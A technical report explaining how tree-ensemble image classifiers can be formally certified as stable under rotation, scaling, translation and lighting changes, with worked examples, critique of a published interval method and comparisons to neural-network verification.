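# Certifying tree-ensemble image classifiers against rotation, scaling, translation and lighting changes

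## Tree ensembles, image transformations and what a certificate says

A tree ensemble is a classifier that adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees. It computes a label from the pixels of a small image, such as "7" for a handwritten digit. A certificate is a proof that the classifier is stable on a given image, meaning that every image in a stated region gets the same label as the original. The region might be all rotations of the digit between 0 and 10 degrees. A proof covers all of these infinitely many angles, while testing can check only some of them, such as a thousand.

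Few people have tried to produce such proofs for tree ensembles under rotation, scaling, translation and lighting changes. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani presented the main method at a 2023 workshop, in *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations*. It encloses the altered images in one interval per pixel and checks the result against the trees. Most related work concerns neural networks, the layered models that dominate image recognition, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

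### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, called splits. Each split compares one pixel with a threshold, and the result determines the next split, until the input reaches a leaf that holds one score per label. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, define a tree as a function that maps each of k disjoint sets of inputs to one output. A perfectly balanced tree of depth d has k = 2^d such sets. Because every split tests a single pixel, each set is a box, meaning all images in which each pixel lies in its own interval, independently of the others. Two widely used libraries, scikit-learn and CatBoost, normally build trees with one-pixel splits, though splits on several pixels at once also exist.

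A random forest averages the B trees it contains, and a gradient boosting machine sums them:

forest: f(x) = (1/B) · (t₁(x) + … + t_B(x))

boosting: f(x) = t₁(x) + … + t_B(x)

Both models predict the label with the highest score (the argmax). A forest grows each tree on a random subset of the training data, while boosting grows the trees in sequence, each compensating for the errors of the earlier ones. Once trained, the two models have nearly the same form. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani treat both as a sum of trees followed by a post-processing step, which divides the sum by B for the forest and either does nothing or rescales the scores into probabilities for boosting. Neither step changes which score is highest, so a proof about the label can use the plain sum.

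In a toy example made up for this report, an image has two pixels, with grey levels x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 255, and can be labelled A or B. Tree 1 first tests whether x₁ is at most 100 and, if not, whether x₂ is at most 150. Tree 2 only tests whether x₂ is at most 60. Together, the two trees divide the square of possible images into five boxes.

| x₁ | x₂ | Tree 1 (A, B) | Tree 2 (A, B) | Average (A, B) | Label |
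|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 100 | at most 60 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.80, 0.20 | A |
| at most 100 | above 60 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.60, 0.40 | A |
| above 100 | at most 60 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.55, 0.45 | A |
| above 100 | above 60, at most 150 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.35, 0.65 | B |
| above 100 | above 150 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.25, 0.75 | B |

The image (100, 80) gets label A, but brightening the first pixel by one grey level changes the label to B. Such abrupt changes make the classifier less stable, but they also make proofs easier, because the scores are constant inside each box and there are finitely many boxes. However, a digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels instead of two, and the number of leaf combinations can grow very quickly as trees are added.

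### How a program rotates an image

To rotate an image, software applies the inverse rotation to each pixel position in the new image to find a source point in the old one, then reads off the grey level there. Moving each old pixel forward to its new place would leave gaps, because rotated positions rarely land on the pixel grid. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022), whose formulas Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani adopt, measures positions from the centre of the image. In an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with rows i and columns j counted from zero, a pixel sits at u = j − (W−1)/2 and v = (H−1)/2 − i.

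| Transformation | Transformation parameter | Source point for output position (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle θ | (u cos θ + v sin θ, v cos θ − u sin θ) |
| Translation | horizontal shift h, vertical shift k | (u − h, v − k) |
| Scaling | factor s > −1 | (u/(1+s), v/(1+s)) |

With s = 0.1, the content grows by 10%. Conventions vary, and *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) divides by the factor itself, so a value of 1 rather than 0 leaves the image unchanged.

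The source point usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then averages the four pixels around it and gives the nearer ones more weight. Writing x(n, m) for the pixel in row n and column m, and (u_m, v_n) for its position, the value at a source point (u, v) is

I(u, v) = Σₙ Σₘ x(n, m) · max(0, 1 − |u − u_m|) · max(0, 1 − |v − v_n|)

The sum runs over the whole image, but a pixel one full unit away or more, in either direction, has weight zero.

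For example (using this report's own arithmetic), suppose a 28 × 28 digit is rotated by 10 degrees. The pixel in row 5, column 20 has position u = 6.5, v = 8.5. The inverse map gives the source point (7.88, 7.24), which lies at row 6.26, column 21.38 of the original image, nearly two pixels from the pixel's own position. The four neighbours of the source point are in rows 6 and 7 and columns 21 and 22, with weights 0.46, 0.28, 0.16 and 0.10. If they hold the grey levels 255, 200, 40 and 0, the new pixel value is about 180, whatever the pixel held before. For the pixels next to the centre, the source point is only about an eighth of a pixel away.

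A source point can also fall outside the image. Yang and colleagues fill such areas with zeros (black) by default, but definitions differ slightly at the border. *TSS* (2020), a work on certification by random smoothing, interpolates over the four neighbouring pixels and sets the value to zero as soon as the source point leaves the image, whereas the formula above fades to zero over one further pixel. The two definitions agree on a digit with a black margin but can differ on a photograph, so a proof for one does not automatically hold for the other.

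Changes of light come last and act on each pixel separately. With intensities on a scale from 0 to 1, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, use the formula

X′ = min(1, max(0, (1+c)X + b))

where c sets the contrast and b the brightness. With c = 0.1 and b = 0.05, a pixel at 0.80 rises to 0.93. A pixel at 0.90 would reach 1.04, and the outer minimum caps it at 1. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani quote this formula but in their own method replace c and b with two lighting offsets, ζL and ζH, the amounts by which each pixel may darken or brighten.

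A pixel's value does not change linearly with the rotation angle. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, by Balunović, Baader and colleagues, tracks one pixel of an MNIST digit through a rotation of up to 45 degrees. Its value was 0.98 at 0.1 radians, 0.92 at 0.4 and 0.44 at 0.7. It fell by 0.06 between the first two angles and by 0.48 between the last two, so the values at a few angles are a poor guide to the values at others.

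### Why a limit on the change per pixel fits badly

Most verification research uses a simpler region, the ℓ∞ ball, which contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some ε. This region is easy to define and describes sensor noise well, but it describes the effect of a moving edge very badly.

Shifting the row of pixels 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255 right by one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 255, 255. A person sees the same stroke, but one pixel has changed by 255 grey levels. An ℓ∞ ball that contains the shifted image therefore needs ε = 255, and a ball that large contains every possible image. Only a classifier that gives every image the same label could be stable on it. A half-pixel shift is little better, by this report's own reasoning. Interpolation turns the edge pixel into 127.5, so ε must be at least 127.5. A uniform grey image at 127.5 lies within that distance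 of every image, so any two such balls share it, and a classifier could be stable on images of at most one label. Yang and colleagues give 4 and 8 grey levels as typical values of ε for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

The ball also lets pixels vary where the transformation cannot change them. Yang and colleagues give the example of a 3 × 3 image scaled up or down by up to 2%. The centre pixel cannot change, while each corner pixel has a range of 0.04 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 10 grey levels. An ℓ∞ ball wide enough for the corners lets the centre vary just as much.

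How much converting to a ball weakens a certificate in practice depends on the verifier, but Mohapatra and colleagues measured the effect for neural networks. For shifts in colour, lighting and angle, they compared certificates from a naive conversion into a ball with certificates from a method that models the change itself. Certificates from the method that models the change reached two to three orders of magnitude further. But the better-fitting region is harder to verify. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, a 2024 paper, calls geometric robustness intrinsically a much harder problem than robustness in a ball, because the pixels vary so nonlinearly.

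### Small rotations that fool neural networks

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested neural networks on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of their size (3 pixels for MNIST). For each image they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, and counted the image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every one. They then repeated the test on networks trained with data augmentation, in which the training images were randomly rotated and shifted within the same range.

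| Accuracy (%) | Unchanged images | One random transformation | Worst on the grid | Worst on the grid, after augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31 | 94.23 | 26.02 | 95.79 |
| CIFAR10 | 92.62 | 60.93 | 2.80 | 58.90 |
| ImageNet | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 | 32.90 |

Augmentation added 1.5 points on ImageNet and 56 on CIFAR10. This work's introduction describes both gains as marginal, and later papers often cite the work for the claim that augmentation does little, but the figures support that only for ImageNet. Even with augmentation, the CIFAR10 network mislabelled transformed versions of about a third of the images it labelled correctly when upright. Training on the worst of ten random transformations did better, reaching 69.17% on CIFAR10 and 52.76% on ImageNet.

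Training against ℓ∞ changes did not carry over to image transformations. On MNIST, it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.02% to 1.20%. A search that followed the gradient of the network's error, the usual way to attack a neural network, lowered the standard CIFAR10 network's accuracy only to 62.69%, while a plain grid search lowered it to 2.80%. Someone who tested the network with only the gradient search would have judged it fairly robust. The failing angles also formed scattered patches rather than one connected range.

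Proofs for neural networks have since become practical at small scale. Cohen and colleagues certify 98 of the first 100 MNIST test images for every rotation of up to 30 degrees either way. They certify 65 out of 100 CIFAR10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, using a network that labels 74 correctly without rotation.

### Why anyone would certify trees on images

The case for using tree ensembles despite those numbers is that they are easier to verify. Törnblom, who works at the aerospace company Saab, and Nadjm-Tehrani want evidence for safety arguments in systems such as avionics, and they hold that the simple structure of trees makes systematic analysis easier. They cite Bastani and colleagues, who trained a neural network to play the video game Pong, extracted a decision tree from it and verified properties of the tree within seconds. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied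 to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021), verification researchers at first ignored single trees because they were too easy to verify to be interesting. Ensembles are harder to verify, and a small but growing number of methods address them.

The practical case for certifying tree ensembles is weaker for images. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe a car that must read road signs on a banked curve, where the sign appears tilted and headlights glare off its surface. But they name no vehicle or product that reads signs with a tree ensemble, and their experiments use handwritten digits and letters. Their best digit ensemble is also less accurate than the plain network of Engstrom and colleagues, labelling 91.61% of test images correctly against 99.31%. For now, the practical case rests on a hypothetical designer who would give up some accuracy for a model that is easier to prove things about.

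### What a certificate says

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani call a classifier stable on an image x if it gives x′ the same label as x for every x′ in the region around x. A stable classifier can still be wrong, so a second measure, robustness (R), is the share of test images that are both correctly labelled and proved stable. Defining stability separately for each image avoids a problem with the noise property that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani state, which must hold around every possible input at once. Only a constant function can satisfy that property if it is taken literally, because any other function has some inputs right beside a threshold.

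A check is sound if it never passes a region that contains a change of label, and complete if it never fails a region in which the label is constant. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement of every formal method, but say that tools often sacrifice completeness for speed or automation. They add that a tool may be sound only for an idealised program, such as one that computes with exact real numbers where the actual software rounds. Methods based on random sampling give weaker assurance because they may pass a region that is not stable, as Yang and colleagues note.

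Abstract interpretation, introduced by Patrick and Radhia Cousot in the late 1970s, is the theory behind many sound but incomplete checks. It replaces a set that is too complicated to handle with a simpler set that contains it. Whatever holds throughout the larger set also holds throughout the original. The simplest version is the interval domain, which keeps only the lowest and highest value of each variable and discards the relationships between variables. For images, the result is a box, with one interval per pixel.

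Ignoring how pixels vary together can make certification fail even when every transformed image gets the same label. The two-pixel ensemble from above shows this (again this report's own example). Suppose a transformation moves light from the second pixel to the first, producing exactly the images (90 + t, 70 − t) for t between 0 and 20. All of them get label A, because the first pixel is at most 100 when t ≤ 10 and the second is at most 60 when t ≥ 10. The interval domain records 90 to 110 for the first pixel and 50 to 70 for the second. That box contains the image (110, 70), which gets label B and which no value of t can produce.

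A check that fails this box is correct about the box, since (110, 70) is a counterexample inside it, but the failure is a false alarm about the transformation. Any claim of soundness or completeness therefore needs to specify a region, because a check can be sound and complete for the box and still fail harmless transformations. Passing the box proves the transformation harmless only if the box contains every image that the transformation can produce.

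## Turning a transformation into one interval per pixel

To build a box for a rotation, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani rotate the image by many angles and record the lowest and highest values each pixel takes. They then widen every interval slightly to allow for changes in lighting. For an MNIST digit, the box has 784 intervals.

The boxes depend only on the image and the transformation, so they can be reused for any number of ensembles. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani say the method also works with other kinds of model and other verifiers.

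### From rotated copies to intervals

The user first chooses a range for the transformation parameter and a number of steps. For MNIST, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani chose rotations from 0 to 10 degrees and 1,001 steps, or one every 0.01 degrees. A certificate is only useful if the transformed images still deserve the original label. For example, a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that a large range includes many images that no longer resemble their label, and they recommend using small ranges and consulting a domain expert.

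For each image, the method then goes through these steps:

1. Generate the list of angles.
2. Rotate the image by each angle, using the inverse map and bilinear interpolation.
3. For each pixel x, collect its values at all s angles in a set λ(x) = {x₁, …, x_s}.
4. Take the minimum and the maximum of λ(x).
5. Subtract the darkening offset ζL from the minimum and add the brightening offset ζH to the maximum.
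6. Subtract the pixel's original value p from both results, and store the two differences as the pixel's margins.

As formulas, the margins are

εL = (min λ(x) − ζL) − p

εH = (max λ(x) + ζH) − p

The method stores margins rather than plain intervals because Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani define stability in terms of changes to pixel values. Their definition covers every image x + ω in which the change ωᵢ to each pixel lies between that pixel's two margins. The verifier they use, VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), has to show that all these images get the same label as x. Adding the pixel's original value p back to the margins cancels it out and leaves an interval from min λ(x) − ζL to max λ(x) + ζH.

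In the paper's example, a pixel starts at p = 5 and the image rotates between 0 and 5 degrees in five steps. The pixel takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4, so the minimum is 1 and the maximum is 6. With both offsets set to 1, the margins are (1 − 1) − 5 = −5 and (6 + 1) − 5 = 2, so the pixel may take any value from 0 to 7.

The five samples do not include the pixel's original value, 5, so the steps cannot include 0 degrees, which would leave the pixel unchanged. The interval still contains 5, but the formula does not guarantee this. For example, a box for rotations between 5 and 10 degrees may well leave out the original image. The check would still make sense, but its result would apply only to the rotated images.

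The published pseudocode rotates the whole image inside the loop over pixels. Run as written, it would perform 784 × 1,001 = 784,784 rotations per digit, by this report's count. Rotating once per angle and keeping a running minimum and maximum for each pixel gives the same intervals with only 1,001 rotations. For 10,000 test images, this reduces the total from about 7.8 billion rotations to 10 million. The pseudocode may only be meant to show the logic.

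### A white bar rotated by up to 10 degrees

This example, with made-up data and calculations done for this report, illustrates the intervals. A black 28 × 28 image has a white vertical bar (grey level 255) in columns 18 to 20, running from top to bottom. Rotating the image by a positive angle tilts the top of the bar to the left. The table shows four pixels at six angles, before accounting for lighting changes.

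| Pixel (row, column) | 0° | 2° | 4° | 6° | 8° | 10° | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 17 (just left of the bar) | 0 | 75.1 | 149.0 | 221.7 | 255 | 255 | 0 to 255 |
| 5, 20 (right edge of the bar) | 255 | 180.4 | 107.8 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 255 |
| 13, 17 (left of the bar, near mid-height) | 0 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 0 to 9.1 |
| 5, 8 (far from the bar) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 |

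The intervals range in width from the whole grey scale for pixels near the top of the bar to zero for pixels far from the bar.

The pixel in row 13 is brightest at about 8 degrees and then darkens slightly. The images at 0 and 10 degrees alone would give the interval 0 to 8.6 and miss the peak, so the method needs many angles in between. Even 1,001 angles might still miss some peaks.

The two pixels in row 5 change in opposite directions, because the bar reaches one as it leaves the other. The box does not capture this link. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani misleadingly describe the image with every pixel at its lower bound and the image with every pixel at its upper bound as the first and last images of the transformed series. In this example, the lower-bound image has both row-5 pixels black, which does not happen at any of the angles.

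### Scaling and translation

For scaling, only the first two steps change. The program generates a list of zoom factors instead of angles and resizes the image by each. For handwritten letters, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used 201 factors from −10% to +10%, in steps of 0.1 percentage points.

When an image is scaled, the treatment of the area outside the frame can affect a pixel's interval more than the image's content does. In the 3 × 3 example from Yang and colleagues, the top-left pixel is 0.55 on a 0 to 1 scale, with 0.50 to its right, 0.53 below it and 0.49 in the centre. By this report's calculation, zooming in by 2% lowers the corner pixel to 0.549 because it blends slightly with its darker neighbours. Zooming out by 2% lowers it to 0.528 because the source point then lies slightly outside the frame, where everything is black. Nearly the whole interval comes from this black padding.

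Yang and colleagues also describe filling the area outside the image with copies of the border pixels. The program pads the original image this way, applies the transformation and crops the result to the original size. With that rule, the corner pixel would stay between 0.549 and 0.550. For a photograph of a road sign, the choice of fill could affect whether the check passes.

Translation has two parameters, a horizontal and a vertical shift, so the program needs a grid of values rather than a list. Shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction, in steps of 0.1 pixels, need 41 × 41 = 1,681 copies of the image. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani say the method also applies to translation but, for lack of space, report results only for rotation and scaling.

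If only shifts by whole pixels matter, sampling is unnecessary because classifying every shifted image gives an exact answer. Shifts of up to 2 pixels produce only 25 images. Mohapatra and colleagues define translation as whole-pixel shifts, and classifying every shifted image took less than a second on their MNIST networks.

Lighting offsets make the set of images infinite again, but each of the 25 shifted copies could get its own small box. With the offsets from the experiments, every interval in such a box would be 5 grey levels wide, whereas in a single box for all shifts, the intervals for pixels near an edge could span the whole grey scale. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani use one box per image, and using a separate box for each shift is this report's suggestion.

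### What the lighting offsets cover

In both experiments, the darkening offset ζL was 2 and the brightening offset ζH was 3. These must be grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale, since an offset of 2 on the 0 to 1 scale would cover every possible value.

The offsets apply to each pixel separately, so one pixel may darken by 2 while its neighbour brightens by 3. This suits Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's scenario, in which light reflects off only some parts of a road sign. However, the offsets are small for this scenario. A change of 3 grey levels is about 1% of the scale, far less than a headlight's glare would cause.

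The box also contains every image produced by a uniform change of brightness, in which all pixels rise or fall by the same amount b, as long as b is between −2 and 3. Each pixel reaches min λ(x) − 2 under the strongest uniform darkening and max λ(x) + 3 under the strongest uniform brightening, so allowing the pixels to vary separately makes the smallest box no larger. However, the box contains far more images than uniform changes can produce. For an unrotated image with no pixel close to black or white, there are six uniform shifts by whole grey levels, from −2 to +3, but 6⁷⁸⁴ combinations of separate shifts.

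The method does not clip its intervals, so they can extend slightly beyond the possible grey levels of 0 to 255. For example, a background pixel that stays black gets the interval −2 to 3. This should be harmless for trees, because they learn their thresholds from actual pixel values and so have none outside that range.

A contrast change, however, multiplies the grey level. A 5% increase in contrast raises a pixel from 200 to 210, well outside an offset of 3. By this report's calculation, offsets of 2 and 3 cover only contrast changes between about −0.8% and +1.2%, and only if the brightness stays the same.

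Larger offsets could cover larger changes of contrast. Covering 5% in both directions takes a darkening offset of 12.75, for a white pixel, and a brightening offset of about 12.1, for a pixel near 243. (Brighter pixels reach the cap at 255 before they have risen that far.) But these offsets would also allow the background to brighten by 12 grey levels, although no change of contrast alters a black pixel.

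An interval that follows the contrast formula avoids this problem. Suppose that contrast c ranges from c_min to c_max and brightness b from b_min to b_max, with b measured in grey levels. If 1 + c is never negative, the interval is

lower end = clip((1 + c_min) · min λ(x) + b_min)

upper end = clip((1 + c_max) · max λ(x) + b_max)

where clip replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 255 by 255.

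This derivation is also this report's own. A higher v cannot lower the new value (1 + c)·v + b because 1 + c is not negative, a higher c cannot lower it because grey levels are not negative, and a higher b always raises it. Clipping does not change the order of values, so the lowest result comes from the lowest v, c and b together, and the highest result from the highest three. The angle, contrast and brightness vary independently, so both extremes can occur, and a narrower interval would miss one of them.

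Yang and colleagues tested networks with contrast changes of up to 5% and brightness changes of up to 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale (2.55 grey levels). The two kinds of interval compare as follows for a pixel that the geometric transformation leaves unchanged.

| Grey level | With offsets 2 and 3 | With contrast ±5%, brightness ±2.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 3 | 0 to 2.55 |
| 100 | 98 to 103 | 92.45 to 107.55 |
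| 200 | 198 to 203 | 187.45 to 212.55 |
| 255 | 253 to 258 | 239.70 to 255 |

The contrast interval is about as narrow as the offsets on a black background and up to five times as wide on bright strokes. Using it would require changing only step 5 of the method. To also allow for uneven reflections, the program could subtract ζL and add ζH after applying the contrast formula.

### Why intervals suit trees

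A split compares one pixel with a threshold t, so the ends of that pixel's interval determine which branches the images in the box can take. If the upper end is at most t, every image in the box takes the "yes" branch. If the lower end is above t, every image takes the "no" branch. Otherwise the box contains images for both branches, and the verifier has to follow both.

In the white-bar example, the pixel near mid-height has the interval −2 to 12.1 once the lighting offsets are included, so a split on this pixel at 100 sends all images in the box the same way. The interval for the pixel just left of the bar in row 5 covers the whole grey scale, so any useful threshold leaves both branches possible.

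The verifier loses no precision when it follows both branches of a split, because cutting a box at a threshold on one pixel leaves two smaller boxes that intervals describe exactly. According to Urban and Miné, Ranzato and Zanella showed that interval analysis is sound and complete for tree ensembles whose splits test one input at a time. That result applies to the box, which can also contain images that the rotation doesn't produce.

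Neural networks lack this advantage because they add pixels together. Suppose two pixels a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and a network computes a + b and a − b, then adds the results. The true outcome is 2a, which lies between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives 0 to 2 for the sum and −1 to 1 for the difference, so it gives −1 to 3 for the outcome. Real networks have many layers, and the excess width can build up from one to the next.

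Network researchers have therefore looked for better descriptions than intervals. Balunović and colleagues bound each pixel by straight lines that depend on the transformation parameters. For their example pixel, the lower line is 0.97 − 0.9φ, where φ is the angle in radians. It falls from 0.97 at 0 degrees to about 0.26 at 45 degrees, while an interval must use a single low value for all angles.

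A sloping bound helps at a single split only if the verifier also tracks the angle. The verifier could then rule out combinations of pixel values that belong to different angles, such as the two black pixels at the edges of the white bar. VoTE uses only intervals. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani list tighter descriptions of the transformed images as future work but do not seem to have published any. The publication list on Linköping University's *Valency Oscar Colaco* page runs to 2026, and the titles after 2023 concern attacks that evade detection, mostly in intrusion detection systems.

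### Why only one geometric change at a time

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani use road signs to motivate scaling and translation, as they do for rotation. A distant sign looks smaller, and a sign slides out of the frame as the car approaches it. Lighting also changes with the time of day. They define a "composite" perturbation as one of the three geometric changes combined with a change in lighting.

The paper gives no reason for allowing only one geometric change at a time, and its example does not supply one. When a car approaches a sign on a banked curve, the sign appears tilted and grows at the same time. Separate certificates for tilt and size would not cover that case. This report's own example of the problem is a single white pixel on a black background. Shifting the image right by up to one pixel can brighten the neighbour on the right, and shifting it down can brighten the neighbour below.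 The neighbour diagonally below and to the right stays black under either shift alone, so its interval is 0 to 0 in both boxes, but the two shifts together can turn it white.

Combining geometric changes is mathematically simple. Yang and colleagues chain the maps and interpolate once at the end. For a rotation by θ combined with a zoom by s, the source point is that of the rotation alone with both coordinates divided by 1 + s. The sampling method could then collect λ(x) over a grid of angles and zoom factors.

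One plausible reason for the restriction is the amount of computation. With the step counts from the experiments, a joint grid has 1,001 × 201 = 201,201 images for each digit, compared with 1,202 for the two changes separately. Mohapatra and colleagues likewise note that, for shifts and patches that hide part of the image, trying all values of one change is feasible, but the number of combinations grows very quickly.

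The width of the intervals is probably a bigger obstacle. If both ranges include "no change", the joint grid contains every image from the separate ones, so no interval can shrink and many will grow. Balunović and colleagues tested intervals on neural networks, counting only test images that the network labelled correctly. For a single rotation or scaling, they certified between 7.1% and 28.4% of the images with intervals, depending on the dataset. For combinations of two or three geometric changes, some with lighting changes as well, they certified at most 3.5%, even though each change had a much smaller range.

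On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Balunović and colleagues combined only one geometric change, rotation by up to 10 degrees either way, with small changes in contrast and brightness. Intervals still certified none of the images, while the sloping bounds certified 71.4%. These figures do not carry over directly to trees, because the networks added further imprecision. The intervals also came from bounding each step of the transformation in turn, which makes them wider than the range between the minimum and maximum of sampled values.

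## Whether the box covers the angles between the samples

The minimum and maximum of the sampled values give narrow intervals, but they come only from the angles the program tried, one every 0.01 degrees for an MNIST digit. A pixel can be slightly brighter at 3.005 degrees than at 3.00 or 3.01, and the box may then leave out the digit rotated by 3.005 degrees. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani call their intervals an over-approximation, meaning that they contain every possible value, but give no argument that this holds between the sampled angles.

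Even a small gap could let a change of label go undetected. In the toy ensemble from earlier, an image whose second pixel is 80 gets label A if its first pixel is at most 100. Suppose the first pixel reaches at most 99.8 at the sampled angles but 100.2 between two of them. If we ignore lighting changes, the box passes even though the image gets label B at an angle between those two samples.

A passed check certifies the digit for rotation only if the box contains every rotated version of it, including those at angles between the samples. A proof is needed because there are infinitely many angles. If only the 1,001 sampled angles mattered, under constant light, one could simply classify 1,001 images. Balunović and colleagues make the same distinction between a finite set of transformed images, where brute force works, and a continuous range, where it doesn't. A failed check still holds if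 the box has to be widened, because the wider box also contains the counterexample.

### How much a pixel can change between two samples

Widening each interval by the most that a pixel can change over half a step makes the box cover the angles between the samples, because every angle is within half a step of a sampled one. The following derivation is this report's own and assumes bilinear interpolation, with black outside the image.

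1. The corner pixels of a 28 × 28 image are the farthest from the centre, at a distance of √(13.5² + 13.5²) ≈ 19.1 pixels.
2. Half a step is 0.005 degrees, or about 0.0000873 radians.
3. The source point moves along a circle around the centre, so over half a step it moves at most 19.1 × 0.0000873 ≈ 0.0017 pixels.
4. Within a square of four neighbouring pixels, the interpolated value changes by at most 255 grey levels per pixel moved horizontally, and by at most 255 per pixel moved vertically. In any direction, the rate is therefore at most 255√2 ≈ 361.
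5. The pixel changes by at most 361 × 0.0017 ≈ 0.6 grey levels.

Step 4 still works even though the pixel value has kinks where the source point crosses from one square of four pixels into the next. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* proves that the largest slope found inside the squares also limits the change across the kinks. That slope is therefore a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a function can change.

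Sampling can miss the most at the kinks. Near a smooth peak the value is nearly flat, so the nearest sample is almost as high as the peak. The value peaks sharply when the source point passes over a single white pixel surrounded by black. If that pixel is in the corner of the image and the peak falls midway between two samples, the sampled maximum is too low by 0.6005 grey levels, and the bound is 0.6008. A margin that works for every image therefore can't be much smaller than the bound.

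The published boxes are wide enough to include this margin, because the lighting offsets widen every interval by 2 grey levels at the bottom and 3 at the top. If 0.6 grey levels of each offset are used for the angles between the samples, the proof covers all rotations from 0 to 10 degrees combined with darkening of up to 1.4 grey levels and brightening of up to 2.4. This makes the claim about angles sound without new computation, but the proven lighting range is smaller than the stated one.

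### Why scaling needs more care

The same calculation gives a worse result for the handwritten letters. The 201 zoom factors are 0.001 apart, so half a step is 0.0005. A pixel at distance r from the centre has its source point at distance r/(1+s), which changes at a rate of r/(1+s)². The rate is highest at s = −0.1, where a corner pixel's source point moves 19.1/0.81 ≈ 23.6 pixels per unit of s.

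| | Rotation, 0 to 10° | Scaling, ±10% |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,001 | 201 |
| Half a step | 0.005° | 0.0005 |
| Farthest the source point can move | 0.0017 pixels | 0.0118 pixels |
| Largest possible change | 0.60 grey levels | 4.25 grey levels |
| Lighting range still proved | −1.4 to +2.4 | none |

A margin of 4.25 exceeds both offsets, so this argument does not prove that the published boxes for letters contain every zoomed letter, even under constant light. The missing proof does not show that any published result is wrong. Using ten times as many zoom factors would reduce the margin to about 0.43.

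A bound computed for each image would also be smaller, because the crude bound assumes the worst contrast at the worst distance. In the white-bar example, the brightness near the middle rows changes only horizontally, by at most 255 grey levels per pixel. For the pixel just left of the bar in row 5, the margin falls to 0.19 grey levels for rotation and 0.55 for scaling. For the pixel near mid-height, whose brightness peaked at about 8 degrees, the rotation margin is 0.01. A pixel whose source point stays in a uniformly black area needs no margin.

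For some transformations, the program could find the exact interval and skip the margin (again by this report's own reasoning). Translation is the easiest case. Between whole-pixel shifts, a pixel's value changes linearly with either the horizontal or the vertical shift when the other is fixed, so its lowest and highest values are at the corners of each one-pixel square of shifts. These corners are whole-pixel shifts. The 25 whole-pixel shifts of up to 2 pixels therefore give exact intervals for all fractional shifts too, and the grid of 1,681 copies described earlier is unnecessary.

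For scaling, a pixel's value is a quadratic function of 1/(1+s) while its source point stays within one square of four pixels. The value's extremes can lie only at the ends of the range, at values of s where the source point enters a new square, or at the turning point of a parabola, and a program can list all of these. The same approach works for rotation, but finding the turning points requires solving an equation of degree four.

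### Enclosures that are sound from the start

Researchers who verify neural networks closed the same gap some years earlier with two groups of methods. One avoids sampling and does all the arithmetic with intervals, while the other samples first and then corrects the result.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced the verifier DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019) and used it to prove robustness to rotation with interpolation, to their knowledge for the first time. Enclosing the whole range of angles at once was too imprecise, so they divided it into small ranges and verified each one separately. If the network is proved robust over every small range, it is robust over the whole range.

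They also reversed the order of the changes, letting each pixel vary first and then rotating every resulting image. The tree method adds its offsets after the rotation, but by this report's reasoning, its box covers both orders. Interpolation weights are never negative and add up to at most 1, so if every original pixel changes by between −2 and +3, the interpolated pixel also changes by between −2 and +3.

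For a small range of the transformation parameter, the verifier of Yang and colleagues first finds an interval for each source coordinate, then turns these into intervals for the interpolation weights, and finally multiplies the weights by the pixel values and adds up the results. The resulting bounds automatically cover every angle in the range. The first two steps don't use the pixel values, so the program can do them once for a whole batch of images. Computing rotation bounds for 256 MNIST digits took 0.0029 seconds, compared with 33.1 seconds for an earlier program that processed them one at a time.

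However, the intervals are wider than necessary. In their 3 × 3 example, the top-left pixel gets the interval 0.53 to 0.57 when the image is scaled by up to 2% either way. By this report's earlier calculation, its true value never rises above 0.55, so the interval is about twice as wide as necessary. This happens because the interval arithmetic doesn't require the four weights to add up to 1, so it allows all of them to be large at once.

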